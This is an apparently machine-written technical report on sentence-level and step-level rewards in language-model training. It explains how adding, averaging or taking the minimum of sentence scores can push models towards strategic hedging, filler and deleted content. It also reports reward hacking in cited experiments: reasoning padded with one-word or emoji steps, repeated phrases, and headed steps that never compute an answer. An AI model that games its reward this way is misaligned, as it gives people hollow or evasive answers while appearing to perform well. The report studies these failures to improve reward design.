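# Sentence-level penalties in training and their effect on hedging and filler in model writing

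## How a model is scored sentence by sentence

In one of the later stages of training a chatbot, a program scores the model's answers, and a learning algorithm makes high-scoring text more likely and low-scoring text less likely. Usually the whole answer gets a single score, but some methods check each sentence or factual claim and lower the score for each fault. These methods are mainly meant to improve accuracy, but the penalties may also change how models write.

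Suppose somebody asks how long the Golden Gate Bridge was the longest suspension bridge in the world, and a model replies in four sentences.

| Sentence | Whole-answer reward | Sentence rewards |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The Golden Gate Bridge opened in 1937. | 0.75 | +1 |
| 2. Its main span of 4,200 feet was the longest in the world. | 0.75 | +1 |
| 3. It kept the record until 1981. | 0.75 | −1 |
| 4. The bridge is a famous landmark. | 0.75 | +1 |

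The third sentence is wrong because the Verrazzano-Narrows Bridge in New York took the record in 1964. A judge that grades the whole reply gives it 0.75, and that grade applies equally to the wrong sentence and the right ones. Scoring each sentence separately gives this one a −1. The model could avoid that penalty by writing 1964, but it could also write that the bridge "may have" kept the record until 1981, leave the date out, or write more sentences like the fourth, which no fact-checker will mark wrong. Only the correct date helps the person who asked. It is an open question whether sentence-by-sentence penalties push models towards the evasive options, and whether they do so more than single scores do.

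### From a score to different wording

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It assigns a probability to every possible next token based on the text so far, then picks one at random according to those probabilities. The *policy* is the model under training, viewed as a rule for choosing the next token.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method behind ChatGPT, uses a second model, the *reward model*, to adjust the policy. Developers train the reward model on people's choices between pairs of answers to the same prompt. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the standard method, which fits the scores so that the difference between two answers' scores predicts which one people prefer. The predicted chance that they prefer answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)), where r is the score. Equal scores mean even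 odds, and a lead of 2 means about 88%. Once the reward model is trained, the policy writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm uses the scores to update the policy. The update usually also includes a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model, called the KL penalty.

As Lambert explains, each token's update is the product of two things. One is the direction in which the model's weights have to move to make that token more likely in that context. The other is a number for how good the result was. In most current methods this number is the *advantage*, which is how much better the answer was than expected. A positive number makes the token more likely, and a negative one makes it less likely. The rule doesn't depend on what the token means, so if the bridge answer gets a positive number, "1981" becomes more likely along with everything else in the answer.

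Many recent factuality experiments use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which calculates an answer's advantage by comparing its score with those of other answers to the same question. Suppose four answers score 0.75, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.25. Their mean is 0.5 and their standard deviation is about 0.18, so the best answer gets an advantage of about +1.4, which GRPO applies to every token in it. An older algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), trains another model to predict the remaining reward at each point, so the advantage varies along the answer. With a whole-answer reward, though, PPO still receives the quality score only at the end.

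In the usual formulation, each token is credited with the sum of all the rewards that come after it. With one reward at the end, every token gets the same total. With rewards of +1, +1, −1 and +1 at the ends of four sentences, the tokens in those sentences get totals of 2, 1, 0 and 1, before the algorithm subtracts the expected total. The second sentence loses a point because of the third, even though the second is accurate. Some methods prevent this by applying each reward only to the tokens of its own sentence.

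### Local judging and local credit

Researchers use "dense" and "fine-grained" for two separable practices. *Local judging* means checking a single sentence, reasoning step or claim at a time instead of the full answer. *Local credit* means giving a separate reward at the end of each sentence or step, so that training can make one part of an answer more likely and another less likely.

*Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) describes a reward that checks each claim against retrieved evidence, then combines the results into one score for the whole answer. In *Sentence-level Reward Model can Generalize Better for Aligning LLM from Human Preference* (2025), a trained scorer instead gives a separate reward at the end of every sentence.

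One kind of "dense" reward involves no local judging. *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chan, Sun and colleagues, 2024) spreads a single score for the complete answer over its tokens, in proportion to the reward model's attention weight on each. All the shares have the same sign, so they don't mark the third sentence of the bridge answer as worse than the second. The paper also proves that any policy optimal under the spread-out reward is optimal under the original. The technique can speed up learning, but it gives no new reason to hedge. The term "dense" is clearest when kept for rewards with local credit.

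Many factuality rewards check each claim separately but give the whole answer a single score. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) reran five training methods and give the formula for one of them, FactGRPO, the reward from *Learning to Reason for Factuality*. If an answer makes T claims and evidence supports S of them, the core of the reward is S/(1 + T). The full formula adds bonuses for detail and relevance. Two more of the five methods check claims in long answers, and only one of these, FactAlign, adds a separate training term for individual sentences. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) optimizes a weighted sum that includes the share of claims that are true (precision) and the share of needed facts that are present (coverage). *Only Say What You Know* (2026) uses two whole-answer rewards as baselines, one graded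 and one binary.

*Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) trains a model to attach a numerical confidence to each claim. The model receives a single reward, the number of correct claims minus a small fixed penalty for every claim, but the update skips the tokens that state the confidence. The factuality reward can therefore make a claim more or less likely without teaching the model to change its stated confidence.

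The reason to go further and use local credit is that a single score does not show which sentence was at fault. This problem is worse in longer answers. In a forty-sentence answer, one false sentence lowers the share of accurate sentences by 2.5 percentage points, and the algorithm needs many such answers to identify which sentence caused the drop. Meanwhile, it rewards the false sentence in every answer that scores well overall.

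*Copying Is Not Grounding* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much sentence-level information is lost when a whole answer receives a single reward. The study covered models that answer from retrieved passages, with a reward equal to the share of sentences that the passages support. It sampled eight answers per question from each of four models on four question sets. Sentences counted as *grounded* if they were in the model's own words, added something to the question and had support in the passages, and as *vacuous* if they needed no evidence. Among the sentences whose probability GRPO would change, it would raise the probability of 75.5% of the grounded ones and 58.8% of the vacuous ones. The checker had judged each sentence separately, but most of that information was lost when the score was applied to the whole answer. The 58.8% figure matters when comparing answer-level and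 sentence-level feedback, because it means that vacuous sentences can become more likely without being rewarded individually.

### Where sentence scores come from

The oldest source of sentence scores is a trained classifier. For mathematics and other reasoning, developers train *process reward models* on steps labelled as correct, neutral or incorrect, and these models output a score at the end of each step. The sentence-level reward model of 2025 avoids these expensive labels by learning from ordinary preferences between complete answers. It scores the text up to the end of a sentence and subtracts the score up to the end of the previous one to get the sentence's contribution. If the running score falls from 1.2 to 0.7, the sentence gets −0.5, which is then scaled by a learned weight. Zeqiu Wu and colleagues had already trained reward models for segments of an answer in 2023, in a question-answering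 experiment that many later papers cite.

For factual claims, the classifier is often an *entailment model*, which estimates whether evidence supports a sentence. Other systems use a general language model to judge the sentence. Either kind of judge can be combined with retrieval. VeriScore, an automatic fact-checker, extracts the checkable claims from an answer and compares each with web search results. *Beyond Math and Code* (Fan, Hao and colleagues, 2026) shows that even a modest training run, with 100 updates, 3 questions per update, 16 sampled answers per question and 5 sentences per answer, takes 24,000 checks.

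Their own system, CorVer, replaces the judge with counting. A model with half a billion parameters extracts a subject and an object from each sentence, such as "Golden Gate Bridge" and "1937". A search index then counts how often the words in the subject and object occur near each other in a fixed copy of Wikipedia. A sentence scores −0.2 for a count of zero, −0.1 for 1 to 4, 0 for 5 to 19, and +0.1 for 20 or more. The score applies only to that sentence's tokens. The complete response also receives one reward for a correct final answer and another for format.

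CorVer's counts are crude because they ignore the relation between subject and object. "Opened in 1937" and "closed in 1937" would earn the same score. When Fan and colleagues checked 700 sentences by hand, 81% of those with counts of 20 or more were correct, as were 24% of those with a count of zero, which would have received the heaviest penalty. Training on the counts still raised accuracy for all six models tested on all five sets of factual questions. On two of the models, training took under two hours on average, compared with ten for a method that uses an entailment model and nearly nineteen for one that uses a language-model judge.

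The study also separated the effect of judging each sentence from the effect of applying each score to its own sentence, which few experiments do. On the trivia set TriviaQA, a Llama model with 3 billion parameters reached 59.6% accuracy when trained without any corpus reward. Adding the corpus scores, averaged into one number per response, raised this to 63.5%, and applying the same scores sentence by sentence raised it to 66.2%. On TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, the three figures were 40.5%, 41.7% and 46.8%, so about four-fifths of the gain there came from applying the scores sentence by sentence. The experiment used only one small model, but the judging was the same in the averaged and sentence-by-sentence versions.

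CorVer also creates the incentive illustrated by the bridge example, because a sentence with no usable subject and object scores 0, which is better than the penalty for a rare fact. A firm sentence that could land only in the top or bottom band must reach the top band more than two-thirds of the time to score higher on average than an empty sentence. The reward for the final answer discourages evasion, since it penalizes a refusal or an empty answer as much as a wrong one, but it does not stop the model from filling its reasoning with safe sentences. That does not seem to have happened. After training, the Llama model's reasoning on 1,000 questions contained slightly more checkable facts per response than before (1.70 against 1.54), and a slightly larger share of them had support (85.0% against 83.7%). However, these were brief responses to questions with short answers, which leave little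 room for padding.

### Hedges, caveats, filler and omissions

The ways a model can avoid a penalty need separate names, because a given reward may encourage one without affecting another. The model can use any of them in place of the third sentence about the bridge, "It kept the record until 1981."

- A **hedge** is wording that weakens a claim: "It *may* have kept the record until *about* 1981."
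- A **caveat** is a sentence or clause that warns of limits, exceptions or risks: "It kept the record until 1981, though sources can differ on how they measure a span."
- **Filler** is text that is unlikely to be marked wrong and does little to answer the question: "It kept the record for a period of time."
- An **omission** leaves out something a good answer needs: "Another bridge later took the record." Here the missing item is the year.

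Pham and colleagues test for one kind of filler by running the fact-checker again with the question in place of the evidence. If the question alone supports the sentence, as with "The song was released" in reply to a question about a song, the sentence is vacuous. The test misses filler that is true but off the subject, such as the remark about the famous landmark. Omissions are harder to detect for any method that reads one sentence at a time, because the missing content isn't in any sentence. Finding them requires a list of what the answer should contain, which is why some rewards measure coverage as well as precision.

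Many hedges are good writing, so this report distinguishes *warranted* hedges, which express real uncertainty, from *strategic* hedges, which soften claims the model has grounds to make firmly. A model can hedge strategically without planning to, because the update rule can produce the habit by making softened wording more likely wherever it scored better. In its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave, OpenAI (2025) tells the assistant to make uncertainty clear whenever needed. It also rules out something similar to strategic hedging by telling the assistant to answer without "excessive qualifications" where there is no moral ambiguity or valid opposing view. For example, when a user asks whether tall people should be allowed to play sports, the approved answer is yes, of course, while the rejected answer begins by calling the question complex.

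The wording of a hedge does not show whether it is warranted or strategic. "Possibly 1964" is warranted if the same model, asked ten times, gives years scattered across three decades, and it looks strategic if the model gives 1964 every time. FAITH, one of the methods that Amatya and colleagues reran, similarly samples several answers to each question during training and uses their agreement to estimate whether the model has the knowledge. Agreement is an imperfect guide, since a model can repeat the same mistake ten times. A checker that is given only the sentence and the evidence has no repeated answers to compare, so it will give both kinds of "possibly 1964" the same score.

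## What adding, averaging or taking the worst sentence score rewards

After a checker scores every sentence, developers need a *combination rule* to turn the scores into a reward. They can add the scores, average them or keep only the worst. An evasion that raises the reward under one rule may lower it under another.

### One answer under four rules

Suppose an answer contains four factual sentences, each with a 0.8 chance of passing the check. The model could add a filler sentence that always passes, replace one claim with filler, delete one claim, or hedge one claim so that its chance of passing rises to 0.95. The table gives the expected score of each version. "Sum" adds +1 for each pass and −1 for each fault. "Penalties only" counts only the −1 for each fault. The last two columns give the average and the minimum of the ±1 scores.

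| Version of the answer | Sum | Penalties only | Average | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.40 | −0.80 | 0.60 | −0.18 |
| Add a filler sentence | 3.40 | −0.80 | 0.68 | −0.18 |
| Replace a claim with filler | 2.80 | −0.60 | 0.70 | 0.02 |
| Delete a claim | 1.80 | −0.60 | 0.60 | 0.02 |
| Hedge a claim | 2.70 | −0.65 | 0.68 | −0.03 |

In the sum column, each original sentence contributes an average of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, while filler contributes 1 and the hedged sentence 0.9. The minimum is +1 if every sentence passes and −1 otherwise. All four sentences of the original answer pass with probability 0.8⁴, or about 0.41, so its expected minimum is 0.41 − 0.59 = −0.18.

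Hedging raises the score under all four rules, since none of them measures the information that a hedge removes. Adding filler helps only under the sum and the average. For an answer with N sentences and F faults, the sum is N − 2F, the penalty total is −F, and the average is 1 − 2F/N. The sum is therefore twice the penalty total plus one point for every sentence. The sum and the penalty total rank answers of equal length in the same order, and the sum's incentive to pad comes entirely from the extra point per sentence. Filler raises the average because the same faults make up a smaller share of the answer.

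Deleting a claim helps when the reward consists only of penalties or is the worst sentence score. With penalties only, the best possible score is 0, which an empty answer is certain to get. Replacing a claim with filler helps under both rules too, but no more than deleting it, so the model has no reason to prefer filler to a shorter answer. Penalties alone should therefore lead to hedging and shorter text. For filler to spread, the reward has to give credit for safe sentences, let them dilute penalties in an average, or come with separate pressure towards length. A minimum word count would be enough, because a model that can't shorten its answer can still avoid penalties by replacing risky claims with filler.

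Even when the developer uses only penalties, the training algorithm can also give credit for safe sentences. Suppose the algorithm subtracts the average sentence score, −0.2 in this example, from each sentence's score before adding them up. A filler sentence with no penalty then scores 0 − (−0.2) = +0.2, so each additional one raises the total by 0.2.

A caveat in its own sentence is scored like filler, while one inside a factual sentence works like a hedge if it makes the checker more lenient. If sentence scores are added, a model could gain a point each time it repeats the same safe caveat, unless something penalizes repetition.

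Local credit doesn't reverse any of these comparisons, but it can make both evasions and corrections easier to learn. Replacing one claim with filler in a forty-sentence answer raises the average score by only 0.01 but raises that sentence's own score by 0.4.

### What a missing term does

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) formally define a measured reward as hackable if it ranks at least one pair of policies in the opposite order from the true reward. Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally important to its owner. If the reward counts only the attic, cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, although the owner would prefer two clean rooms. If the reward leaves out only the kitchen, no such reversal is possible among the robot's fixed plans. Whether leaving something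 out of a reward is harmful therefore depends on whether the missing part can outweigh what remains.

An answer that qualifies every claim may have no faults and still tell the reader almost nothing. A count of faults ranks such an answer above a firm answer with one mistake, even though the firm answer may be far more useful.

The table also shows how large a deduction for lost information would have to be to remove the incentive to hedge. It would have to exceed the gain from hedging one claim, which is 0.30 under the sum, 0.15 under penalties only, about 0.15 under the minimum and 0.075 under the average. Such a deduction can still leave warranted hedges in place, because hedging gains more when the claim is doubtful. Under the sum, a deduction of 0.4 would outweigh the 0.30 points gained by moving a claim from 0.8 to 0.95, but not the 0.8 points gained by moving one from 0.5 to 0.9.

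In every column of the table, at least one other evasion gains more than hedging, but hedging leaves most of the content in place. A coverage test that checks for the year 1964 would detect a deletion or a vague replacement, but it might accept "possibly 1964" as readily as "1964". A hedge also takes only a word or two, so the model can start hedging without changing much else in its writing.

### Which claims are worth keeping

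A model's claims are not all equally likely to be true. Suppose the four claims have chances of 0.95, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.55, which still average 0.8. The weakest claim has an expected score of 0.1, so deleting it lowers the total by 0.1 but raises the average from 0.6 to 0.77. The next weakest claim is then below the new average, so deleting it raises the average again, and this continues until only the safest claim is left.

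Of the four rules, only the sum sets a fixed, reachable standard for including a claim. When rewards and penalties are equal, including a claim raises the expected score if it has more than a 50% chance of passing. More generally, if a pass adds a to the score and a fault subtracts b, the threshold is b/(a + b), so a penalty three times the reward raises the threshold to 75%. Under penalties only, or under the minimum, dropping any claim with less than a 100% chance of passing raises the expected score.

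*Baichuan-M3* (2026), the technical report on a medical language model, describes two ways a model can respond to the usual averaging penalty, which is the number of hallucinated claims divided by the total. The model can lower this fraction by adding many true statements of little value, or it can become overly conservative and shorten its answers. If two claims in ten are false, the penalty is 0.2. Adding ten trivial truths lowers it to 0.1, although both errors remain. The support ratio in FactGRPO has a similar weakness, and Amatya and colleagues found that its reward rose with the number of true but irrelevant claims. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that models in its experiments commonly reduced their errors by giving overly brief or uninformative answers.

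The claim-level reward in *Think Through Uncertainty* is a sum with a different threshold. It subtracts 0.6 for every claim, so a correct claim scores +0.4 and a false one −0.6, and a claim raises the expected reward only if it is more than 60% likely to be correct. The paper's stated reason for the deduction is that even a wild guess would otherwise have a positive expected value. The deduction does not deter safe filler, though. A trivial claim that is certain to pass scores 0.4, twice the expected 0.2 for an informative claim with a 0.8 chance of being correct. To prevent such filler, the method relies on separate checks of relevance and verifiability, and an answer that fails any of them gets a total reward of −1.

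Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, added up three kinds of reward in their question-answering experiment. Each sentence earned +1 or −1 for factual accuracy, with a weight of 0.5. Each clause, marked off by commas and semicolons, earned +1 or −1 for being relevant and free of repetition, with a weight of 0.3. A third reward, given at the end of the answer, scored its completeness. Before the completeness reward, a true but irrelevant sentence earns 0.5 − 0.3 = +0.2 if it has one clause and loses 0.1 if it has two.

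Their results fit this arithmetic. As they raised the relevance weight from 0.2 to 0.3 and then 0.4, the average length of answers fell from 110 to 99 and then 75. When they removed the relevance reward in a separate comparison, the average length rose from 102 to 179. The model had begun copying large amounts of text from the passages it was given, and copied sentences are likely to pass a factual check. The completeness reward also encouraged copying, so it's unclear from these results how much of the extra length came from summing the sentence scores.

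### The minimum rule in practice

Scoring an answer by its worst sentence may help protect against filler, since no amount of safe text can make up for one fault. It also penalizes long answers. If each sentence independently has a 95% chance of passing, a four-sentence answer passes 81% of the time, a sixteen-sentence answer 44%, and a forty-sentence answer 13%. PURE, a method for training models on reasoning steps, also bases its local credit on a minimum.

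Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested a whole-answer version in *From Refuse to Richness*. Their "FACT-ONLY" reward is 1 if an answer has no unsupported or contradictory sentence and 0 otherwise. This ranks answers the same way as the minimum of ±1 sentence scores, and GRPO's standardization removes the difference in scale. They trained two models with this reward and measured coverage with a checklist of key points that a good answer to each question should include.

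| Model | Fully supported answers | Coverage score | Factual sentences per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, before | 21.4% | 0.459 | 16.0 |
| Qwen3-4B, after | 41.2% | 0.334 | 11.7 |
| DeepSeek 8B, before | 20.6% | 0.364 | 19.4 |
| DeepSeek 8B, after | 51.2% | 0.163 | 8.6 |

The share of fully supported answers about doubled on the first model and rose by even more on the second, but both models wrote fewer factual sentences and covered less of the required content. In early runs on the DeepSeek model, answers shrank sharply within a few training steps. The researchers added a fixed penalty for answers too short to judge, but the number of factual sentences still fell by more than half. This is strong evidence that models can respond to the minimum rule in practice by deleting sentences, although the figures don't show whether the remaining sentences contained more hedges.

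Another of their rewards also gives credit for supported sentences. It starts with the same all-or-nothing score and adds 0.1 × log(1 + S), where S is the number of supported sentences, plus a small bonus for beating the original model's answer in a direct comparison. On Qwen, the number of factual sentences rose to 19.9, above where it had started, but coverage was still slightly lower than before training. The model was writing more supported sentences without including more of what the questions called for. On DeepSeek, the number of factual sentences stayed low, at 8.9, perhaps because the credit for extra sentences is so small. Going from ten supported sentences to twenty adds only about 0.06 to the reward, while a single unsupported sentence can lower it by a full point.

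### What the simple model leaves out

The four-rule example treats errors as independent, which affects the expected minimum but not the expected sum or average. If the model has confused two bridges, all its claims may be wrong together. In the extreme case, where the four sentences always pass or fail as a group, the whole answer passes 80% of the time. Deleting or hedging one sentence then gains nothing, because the other three still fail together. The pressure to shorten an answer is strongest when each sentence adds a separate risk of failure.

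The example also assumes a fixed judge that scores hedged claims more leniently. A judge might instead ignore the word "possibly" and check the underlying date, so the hedge would gain nothing, or it might mark the sentence down for vagueness. Developers can also retrain a judge after they notice filler getting through. The increase from 0.8 to 0.95 is hypothetical, and only measurements on real judges can show how often hedging raises a score.

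The example also leaves out the KL penalty, which weakens the incentives without reversing them. A policy that optimally balances reward against drift from the starting model multiplies that model's odds of choosing one answer over an otherwise similar one by e^(r/β), where r is the answer's lead in reward and β is the weight of the penalty. If the starting model chooses the hedged version 5% of the time and the hedge gains 0.3, as it does under the sum, the hedged version's share rises to about 13% with β at 0.3 and about 51% with β at 0.1. Both weights are within the range that Wu and colleagues tried, so the same combination rule can lead to mild or dominant hedging depending on a setting unrelated to the judge.

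### Local rewards that leave the best policy unchanged

Badly chosen local rewards caused problems long before researchers trained chatbots. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998), a program learned to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. At first, Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded the program for riding towards the goal but did not penalize it for riding away. It rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres near the starting point, collecting the reward each time it headed towards the goal.

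Klassen's lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), give a small example of this. Every move loses 1 point, and reaching the goal earns 100. To speed up learning, the designer adds 3 points for each move towards the goal. A move forward now earns 2 points and a move back loses 1, so each trip forward and back gains 1 point. With no time limit, going back and forth eventually earns more than reaching the goal.

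The remedy is to take the 3 points away again when the bicycle moves back. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, generalized this into *potential-based reward shaping*. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), its *potential*, and adds a reward for each move from s to the next state s′:

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less. With no discounting, γ is 1 and the added reward is the change in potential. In the bicycle example, a move forward raises the potential by 3 and a move back lowers it by 3, so the round trip lowers the total reward by 2, as it did before the designer added anything.

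The best policy stays the same because the intermediate potentials cancel when the added rewards are summed. If a model passes through states with potentials 0, 3, 5 and 4, the added rewards are +3, +2 and −1, which sum to 4 − 0, the last potential minus the first. With discounting, the total added after T moves is γᵀΦ(last state) − Φ(first state) (*Calculus on MDPs*, 2022). Every answer to a given prompt has the same first state, the prompt, but the last state can differ. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) therefore notes that tasks with an end need a potential of zero in every final state. Shaping then adds the same constant to every answer, so it can't change their order.

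Ng and colleagues also proved that any addition without this form can make a worse policy optimal in some task, unless the designer knows more about how the task works. The exception is an addition that only rescales the original reward by a positive factor. They traced several well-known failures of reward shaping to additions without this form.

Ordinary sentence scores fail the final condition because their total doesn't return to zero at the end. For text, the state is everything written so far, so a designer could define the potential as the running total of sentence scores. Each sentence's score would then be a change in potential. But an answer with four passing sentences would finish at 4 and one with five at 5, so the extra sentence changes which answer is best, as another lap does in the bicycle example. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) finds the same gap in rewards that language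 models write for other learning systems, and warns that repeated step bonuses can favour longer runs or delay the ending.

A better potential would be the expected final score, given the text so far. A sentence would then earn only the amount by which it raised that expected score. Filler that left it unchanged would earn nothing, and an unnecessary hedge would lose points if the final score measured usefulness. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) uses this as an ideal for crediting individual steps in computer-checked proofs. The reward would be positive along a valid proof, negative at the first error and zero after it. The paper claims no formal guarantee for its own method, because nobody knows the true expected score at each step. For open-ended writing, it is also hard to define a good final score.

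Chan and colleagues present their attention-based reward as potential-based shaping, but its potential at the end of an answer is the whole-answer score, not zero. In the basic version, the token shares add up to that score, and the model receives it again at the end. Every answer's total is therefore twice its original score, so the ranking of answers stays the same.

### Paying each sentence for the toxicity it adds

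Wu and colleagues tested a way of rewarding each sentence that doesn't change which policy is best. In an experiment separate from their work on question answering, they trained GPT-2 large, an early language model, to continue prompts that tend to produce toxic text. They scored the text with Perspective, a classifier that rates toxicity from 0 (not toxic) to 1 (toxic). One version of the model received a single reward at the end, equal to 1 minus the toxicity of the whole text. The other received a reward after every sentence, equal to the text's toxicity before that sentence was added minus its toxicity afterward.

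Suppose the rating starts at 0.10 and the next three sentences bring it to 0.15, 0.60 and 0.40. The rewards are −0.05, −0.45 and +0.20. They add up to −0.30, which is also the starting rating minus the final one. In general, if T₀ is the toxicity at the start and Tₙ the toxicity after the last sentence, the payments telescope:

(T₀ − T₁) + (T₁ − T₂) + … + (Tₙ₋₁ − Tₙ) = T₀ − Tₙ

The whole-answer reward is 1 − Tₙ. For a given prompt, the two totals differ only by a constant, so without discounting they rank every continuation in the same order. An extra sentence increases the reward only if it lowers the rating of the whole text. The 2025 sentence-level reward model also uses differences as rewards, but its learned weights keep them from cancelling exactly.

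Training with sentence rewards reduced toxicity more than training with the whole-answer reward. The researchers sampled four continuations of each test prompt, took the toxicity score of the most toxic one and averaged these scores over prompts. The average was 0.192 for the untrained model, 0.130 after training with the whole-answer reward and 0.081 with the sentence rewards. Toxicity also fell faster during training with sentence rewards. The text was more fluent too, as measured by *perplexity*, which is how poorly another language model predicts the text. Lower perplexity indicates more fluent text, and it was 9.58 for the untrained model, 11.75 with the whole-answer reward and 9.77 with the sentence rewards.

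The comparison isn't perfectly matched, because the researchers used a KL weight of 0.3 for the whole-answer version and 0.1 for the sentence version. They searched over settings and chose values that gave the two versions similar perplexity. They had found that a higher weight lowers perplexity and raises toxicity, so the sentence version's lower weight probably explains some of the difference in toxicity. It would not explain why the sentence version was also more fluent. The continuations were at most 48 tokens long, enough for only a few sentences, and the researchers didn't measure how informative they were.

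Even so, the two models ended up quite far apart after training on rewards that rank every text identically. Potential-based shaping guarantees that the best policy stays the same, but a real training run stops well before reaching that policy, and local credit can change how far and in which direction the model moves. Shaping also preserves any weakness in the whole-text score. If Perspective rates an insult as milder when a polite sentence follows it, shaping rewards the polite sentence for the difference, and the whole-text reward would have favoured adding it too.

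## What happened when reasoning steps were rewarded one by one

Mathematics offers the clearest test of step-by-step rewards, because the final answers show whether higher step scores reflect better problem solving. If the scores rise while fewer answers are correct, the model has learned to earn reward without solving the problems. This evidence comes from worked solutions rather than prose, so it applies to filler and hedging only by analogy. But it does show how real models respond when training combines many small scores by adding them, averaging them or taking the minimum.

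### Adding up easy steps

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, used PPO to train a small Qwen model on math questions. One version of the reward counted only correct final answers. Another added scores from a process reward model, which rated every step from 0 to 1. On the MATH benchmark, the model solved 24.9% of problems before training and 30.6% after training on final answers alone. With the step scores, it solved 11.2% after one pass through the training data and got worse in later passes.

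The solutions had filled up with tiny steps. Asked for the tenth term of a sequence, the model began with steps such as "Understand pattern" and "Find known numbers", which scored above 0.95. By the end, its steps consisted of a single word or an emoji. Some of these scored as little as 0.12, but no step could score below zero, so each one still raised the total, which reached 146. A correct final answer added only 5. Padding of this kind is expected under the sum rule, and it occurred even though the process reward model rated the late steps as probably wrong.

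Gao and colleagues tested possible fixes by inserting repeated or meaningless text into correct solutions and checking which version scored higher. With a fixed penalty per step, the padded version could still outscore the original. Dividing by length helped, but a solution that repeated its last sentence enough times still scored higher. Two other fixes worked better. One subtracts a threshold from each step's score and keeps only negative results, so with a threshold of 0.8, a step scoring 0.95 gets 0 and a step scoring 0.3 gets -0.5. The other gives each step its own score minus the next step's score, so the intermediate scores cancel and extra steps can't raise the total. Training with both brought accuracy to 31.4%, less than a point above training on final answers alone.

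Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2025), in *Linking Process to Outcome*, saw the same pattern in a larger, 7-billion-parameter model. They trained it with two existing types of process reward model and measured repetition as the share of two- or three-word sequences that had already appeared in the solution. The reward climbed quickly, repetition came close to its maximum, and accuracy fell. One solution made a mistake summing a series, then repeated "Let's solve the first 9 terms" until the text broke down into "Let9".

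### Credit from the sum and from the minimum

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, blamed the usual practice of crediting each step with a sum of rewards. Their method, PURE, uses the minimum instead. If a solution has step rewards r₁ to rₙ and its worst step is step w, the two versions of the credit for step t are:

- **Summed:** rₜ + rₜ₊₁ + … + rₙ
- **Min-form:** the lowest of rₜ, …, rₙ if t is at or before w, and 0 if t is after w

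PURE approximates the minimum by multiplying each reward by a weight and then adding the results as before. The weight for step i is e^(−rᵢ/T) divided by the sum of the same expression over all steps. Lower rewards get larger weights, and as T approaches zero, the step with the lowest reward gets all the weight.

The paper works through an attempt at a problem about rotating a complex number. The first three steps are "thinking" that describes the approach, and the other six try to carry it out. The step rewards below follow from the summed credits by subtraction, and the min-form column uses T = 1.

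| Step | Type | Step reward | Summed credit | Min-form credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Thinking | 0.97 | 2.54 | −0.14 |
| 2 | Thinking | 0.75 | 1.57 | −0.19 |
| 3 | Thinking | 0.99 | 0.82 | −0.23 |
| 4 | Solving | 0.90 | −0.17 | −0.27 |
| 5 | Solving | −0.53 | −1.07 | −0.32 |
| 6 | Solving | 0.70 | −0.54 | −0.21 |
| 7 | Solving | −0.70 | −1.24 | −0.25 |
| 8 | Solving | −0.22 | −0.54 | −0.08 |
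| 9 | Solving | −0.32 | −0.32 | −0.05 |

The thinking steps' scores add up to 2.71 and the solving steps' scores to −0.17, so the model would have scored higher by stopping after step 3. Summed credit makes all three thinking steps more likely and all six solving steps less likely, including steps 4 and 6, which scored well themselves. Min-form credit makes every step less likely, with the largest reduction at step 5, the first mistake. In training, the researchers set T to 0.1, which brings the credit much closer to a true minimum. At that setting, the first seven steps would each get between −0.58 and −0.66 and the last two almost nothing, so the model can't gain credit from a good opening to a failed solution.

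With summed credit, the model learned to write reasoning steps without solving the problem. Once, when asked to calculate 1/cos²10° + 1/sin²20° + 1/sin²40°, it wrote seven steps with headings, including "Simplify the Expression by Combining Constant Terms". In the last step, it said to add the results to get the final value, but it had not calculated any.

Training with summed credit collapsed at step 25 on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. By step 80, the model's average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks was about 30%, down from 39.5% before training. With min-form credit, the best saved version reached 49.3% according to the paper, although the five scores it lists average 48.3%. That matches training on final answers alone, but the runs with step rewards needed only about 30% as many training steps to reach a given accuracy on one benchmark.

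Min-form credit only delayed the reward hacking, which began at step 270. Adding a reward for correct final answers on a tenth of the problems kept training stable and raised the average to 53.3%. Most of that gain came from one benchmark, AMC23, where accuracy rose from 60% to 82.5%, but the average also rose by two to three points on the other two models tested.

*When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) reports a similar failure in AI agents that edit video. The process reward encouraged the agents to inspect the footage, reason and reflect. After 30 updates, this reward kept rising while the reward for the finished edit fell. The agent ran out of room before finishing in 44.1% of attempts, compared with 0.3% when training rewarded only the result. The problem eased when the researchers phased out the process reward between updates 20 and 30.

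### One giant step, or none

Cheng and colleagues found two more failures, both of which led to fewer steps. In one, the model stopped writing blank lines, which the scorer treated as the ends of steps, so the whole solution counted as a single step. One of these solutions gave the length of a triangle's median as √545 instead of 30.

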